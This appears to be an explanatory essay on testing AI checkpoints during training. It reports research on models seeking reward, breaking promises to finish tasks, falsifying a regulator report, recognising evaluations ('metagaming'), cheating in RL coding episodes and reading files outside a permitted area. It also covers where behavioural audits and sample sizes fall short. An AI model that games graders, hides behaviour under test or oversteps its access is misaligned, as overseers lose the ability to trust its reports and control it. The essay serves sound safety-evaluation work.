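A checkpoint can fail a test of an ability that a little more training would reveal. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. One task, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model's score on this task stayed flat throughout pretraining, even with worked examples in the prompt.

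They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on 6,000 examples of the task. All of the checkpoints improved, and later ones generally ended up better than earlier ones. Since every checkpoint received the same fine-tuning, pretraining must have been building something useful for the task even while the score without fine-tuning stayed flat. Fine-tuning didn't help on tasks that the model had already learned in pretraining.

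Sun and Dredze had checkpoints from only one small model, and none of their tasks was dangerous. Still, developers who want to rule out a dangerous ability should fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint and test that copy. Otherwise, an ability that fine-tuning could have revealed much earlier could seem to emerge suddenly in the next training stage.

Refusals can also conceal an ability, so Anthropic ran some of its tests related to biological weapons on an earlier "helpful-only" checkpoint without the usual safeguards. Testing such a checkpoint helps measure what a model can do, but not whether the released model would do it.

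### After the last capability stage

Later training on capabilities can erode refusals, so developers should repeat their refusal tests after that training and before adding more safety training. The added safety training could hide the damage without showing what caused it.

RL can also change why a model behaves well, which is harder to test because different motives can lead to the same behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader to distinguish trying to please it from trying to do what developers intend. They studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a single RL run that trained capabilities without any safety training.

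In one test for reward seeking, two copies of a checkpoint were fine-tuned on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, for instance, OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones; in the other, these preferences were reversed. If each copy tends to write what the grader prefers according to its documents, the model is seeking reward.

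The researchers could have described the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognize that it was being tested. They also found that describing only one party's preference was not enough, because a model that learns the grader likes single quotes may assume users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

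Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. The documents explained what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the copies had no example to imitate.

Four parties appeared in the documents: the grader, OpenAI's leadership, users, and a fictional EU law that served as a control. With six pairs of parties, three choices of coding style and two directions, the researchers needed 36 copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in total. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

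They measured the gap between two copies in log-odds. If p₁ is how often a copy uses single quotes when it believes the grader prefers them, and p₂ is how often it does so when it believes the other party does, the gap is

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

The gap is about 2.2 both when p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 50% and when p₁ = 50% and p₂ = 10%, so the measure doesn't penalize a style for already being common or rare. A positive gap means that the model agrees with the grader.

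On average, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but weaker and less consistent on two other sets, one of which used realistic programming exercises.

In a further experiment, the conflict was between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the job. The table shows how often it broke its promise:

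| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. When both checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one kept its promise 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the earlier one. An ordinary honesty test could therefore make the late checkpoint look safer if the model inferred that the test rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar on a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators.

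### How far to trust the o3 result

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to favor the grader, the leadership and users, respectively. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version favored. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to favor users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since that version had still shifted toward users compared with the original model.

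The method also worked on models that other researchers had trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used RL to make two models into reward hackers that tampered with the tests for their code. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, which Redwood thought had learned the hacking less deeply, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

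Later checkpoints might be better at learning from the documents, or recall more of them because they reason for longer. But either effect would probably have widened the gaps between the other parties too, and those gaps changed little. If some documents were more convincing than others, that could bias the results at any one checkpoint, but it can't easily explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

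The main weakness is that all four checkpoints come from one run of one model, so we don't know how typical the trend is. Most of the tasks were also short. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model might just be due to a poor setup. And because the run included no safety training, we can't tell from the results how the released o3 would behave.

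Anthropic's finding that grader awareness stayed roughly flat during Mythos 5.1's RL run is compatible with the o3 result. Anthropic counted how often the model mentioned a grader in its reasoning, while Højmark and colleagues measured whether beliefs about the grader changed a model's behavior. A model can mention a grader and then ignore it, or act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning one.

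Running the o3 test after capability training could reveal a dependence on the grader that later safety training would hide. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training as well as after deployment. They suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could be a sign that a grader has begun to reward something developers didn't intend, though nobody has yet shown that this works during a live run.

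### On the finished model

Earlier checks can't replace a test of the finished model, because even the last steps can change its behavior. Merging two copies of Beam, for example, made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The product around the model can also affect behavior. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse with its safeguards than without them. The safeguards pass some requests to older models, which answered a few that Fable 5.1 would have refused.

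A finished model may also be good at recognizing tests. OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for the more serious kinds of misbehavior about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what the company's alignment tests can show.

Asking whether a model knows it is being tested may be too narrow. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario. Models sometimes use "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, so a model might adjust its behavior because it expects a reward, without concluding that it is being evaluated.

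### How many answers a test needs

Rare behaviors require large samples. If a behavior occurs in a share p of answers, the chance of not seeing it in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95% probability, we need

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a behavior that occurs 1% of the time, this gives 299 answers. The number grows roughly as 3/p:

| How often the behavior occurs | Answers needed at one checkpoint | Answers needed at 20 checkpoints |
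|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 599,120 |

The answers must be independent. Suppose a model always misbehaves on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. If a developer collects 299 answers to a single prompt, the chance of seeing the behavior is only 1%. The 299 answers should come from 299 different prompts, chosen to resemble the situations that matter.

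Showing that a behavior has become more common also takes many more answers than seeing it once. A developer would need about 2,300 answers from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

Some dangerous behaviors are so rare that running enough tests to catch them is hardly practical. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model in its automated behavioral audit. A behavior that occurs in one session in 10,000 would have about a 66% chance of never appearing in an audit of that size. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its permitted area in one of thousands of trials. Anthropic writes that no feasible number of sessions could characterize some rare behaviors well, and considers this an inherent limit of behavioral tests.

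### What frequent testing costs

Anthropic generally tests several checkpoints of a model during training. It bases its decision about catastrophic risk on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It also tested alignment continuously after pretraining. But most of the results in the *System Card* come from the final checkpoint, so outsiders can't see most of the trends.

For a fixed total number of answers, spreading tests over many checkpoints gives a better idea of when a problem began but makes rare problems harder to find before release. With 5,980 answers, a developer can test 20 checkpoints for behaviors that occur 1% of the time, or test only the finished model for behaviors that occur just 0.05% of the time.

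Some checks require little work beyond grading because RL already produces the answers to grade. Anthropic sampled episodes from every step of Mythos 5.1's RL run and had another model look for cheating. In one large group of coding tasks, about 0.06% of episodes involved cheating that earned a reward, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. The rate was roughly stable throughout the run. This kind of check can cover a whole run, but it only covers situations that appear in training.

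The o3 test is among the more compute-intensive ones. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, so the 36 copies of one checkpoint required around 720 million, before any testing. The honesty experiment needed only two copies per checkpoint. A reasonable schedule would be to run tests that need little compute often, and save the compute-intensive ones for the five points in training or for when a smaller test gives an odd result.

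More tests mean more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, 20 tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Developers should repeat a surprising test with new prompts before they change the training.

A developer who releases the checkpoint with the best safety score will tend to overestimate its safety, because the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all comply with 10% of harmful requests, and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 299. The best-scoring one will typically seem to comply with only about 7%. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new requests corrects this error.

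Testing with new requests doesn't help if a checkpoint scores well because it recognizes tests. Suppose one checkpoint complies with 4% of harmful requests both in tests and in ordinary use, while another complies with 1% in tests and 8% in use. A developer who goes by the score will release the second, however many requests the test contains. Developers can also end up with such a model more gradually if they keep adjusting training until a particular test score improves.

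Developers can limit this by keeping some tests out of all decisions about training and checkpoint selection, and making those tests different in kind. Anthropic says that, except where noted, its alignment tests don't share prompts, tools or detailed scenarios with training. That makes it harder for a model to learn the tests directly. But a developer who uses them to compare many checkpoints can still select for passing the tests. A test like the one for o3 is useful because it measures whether good behavior depends on what the model believes the grader wants.
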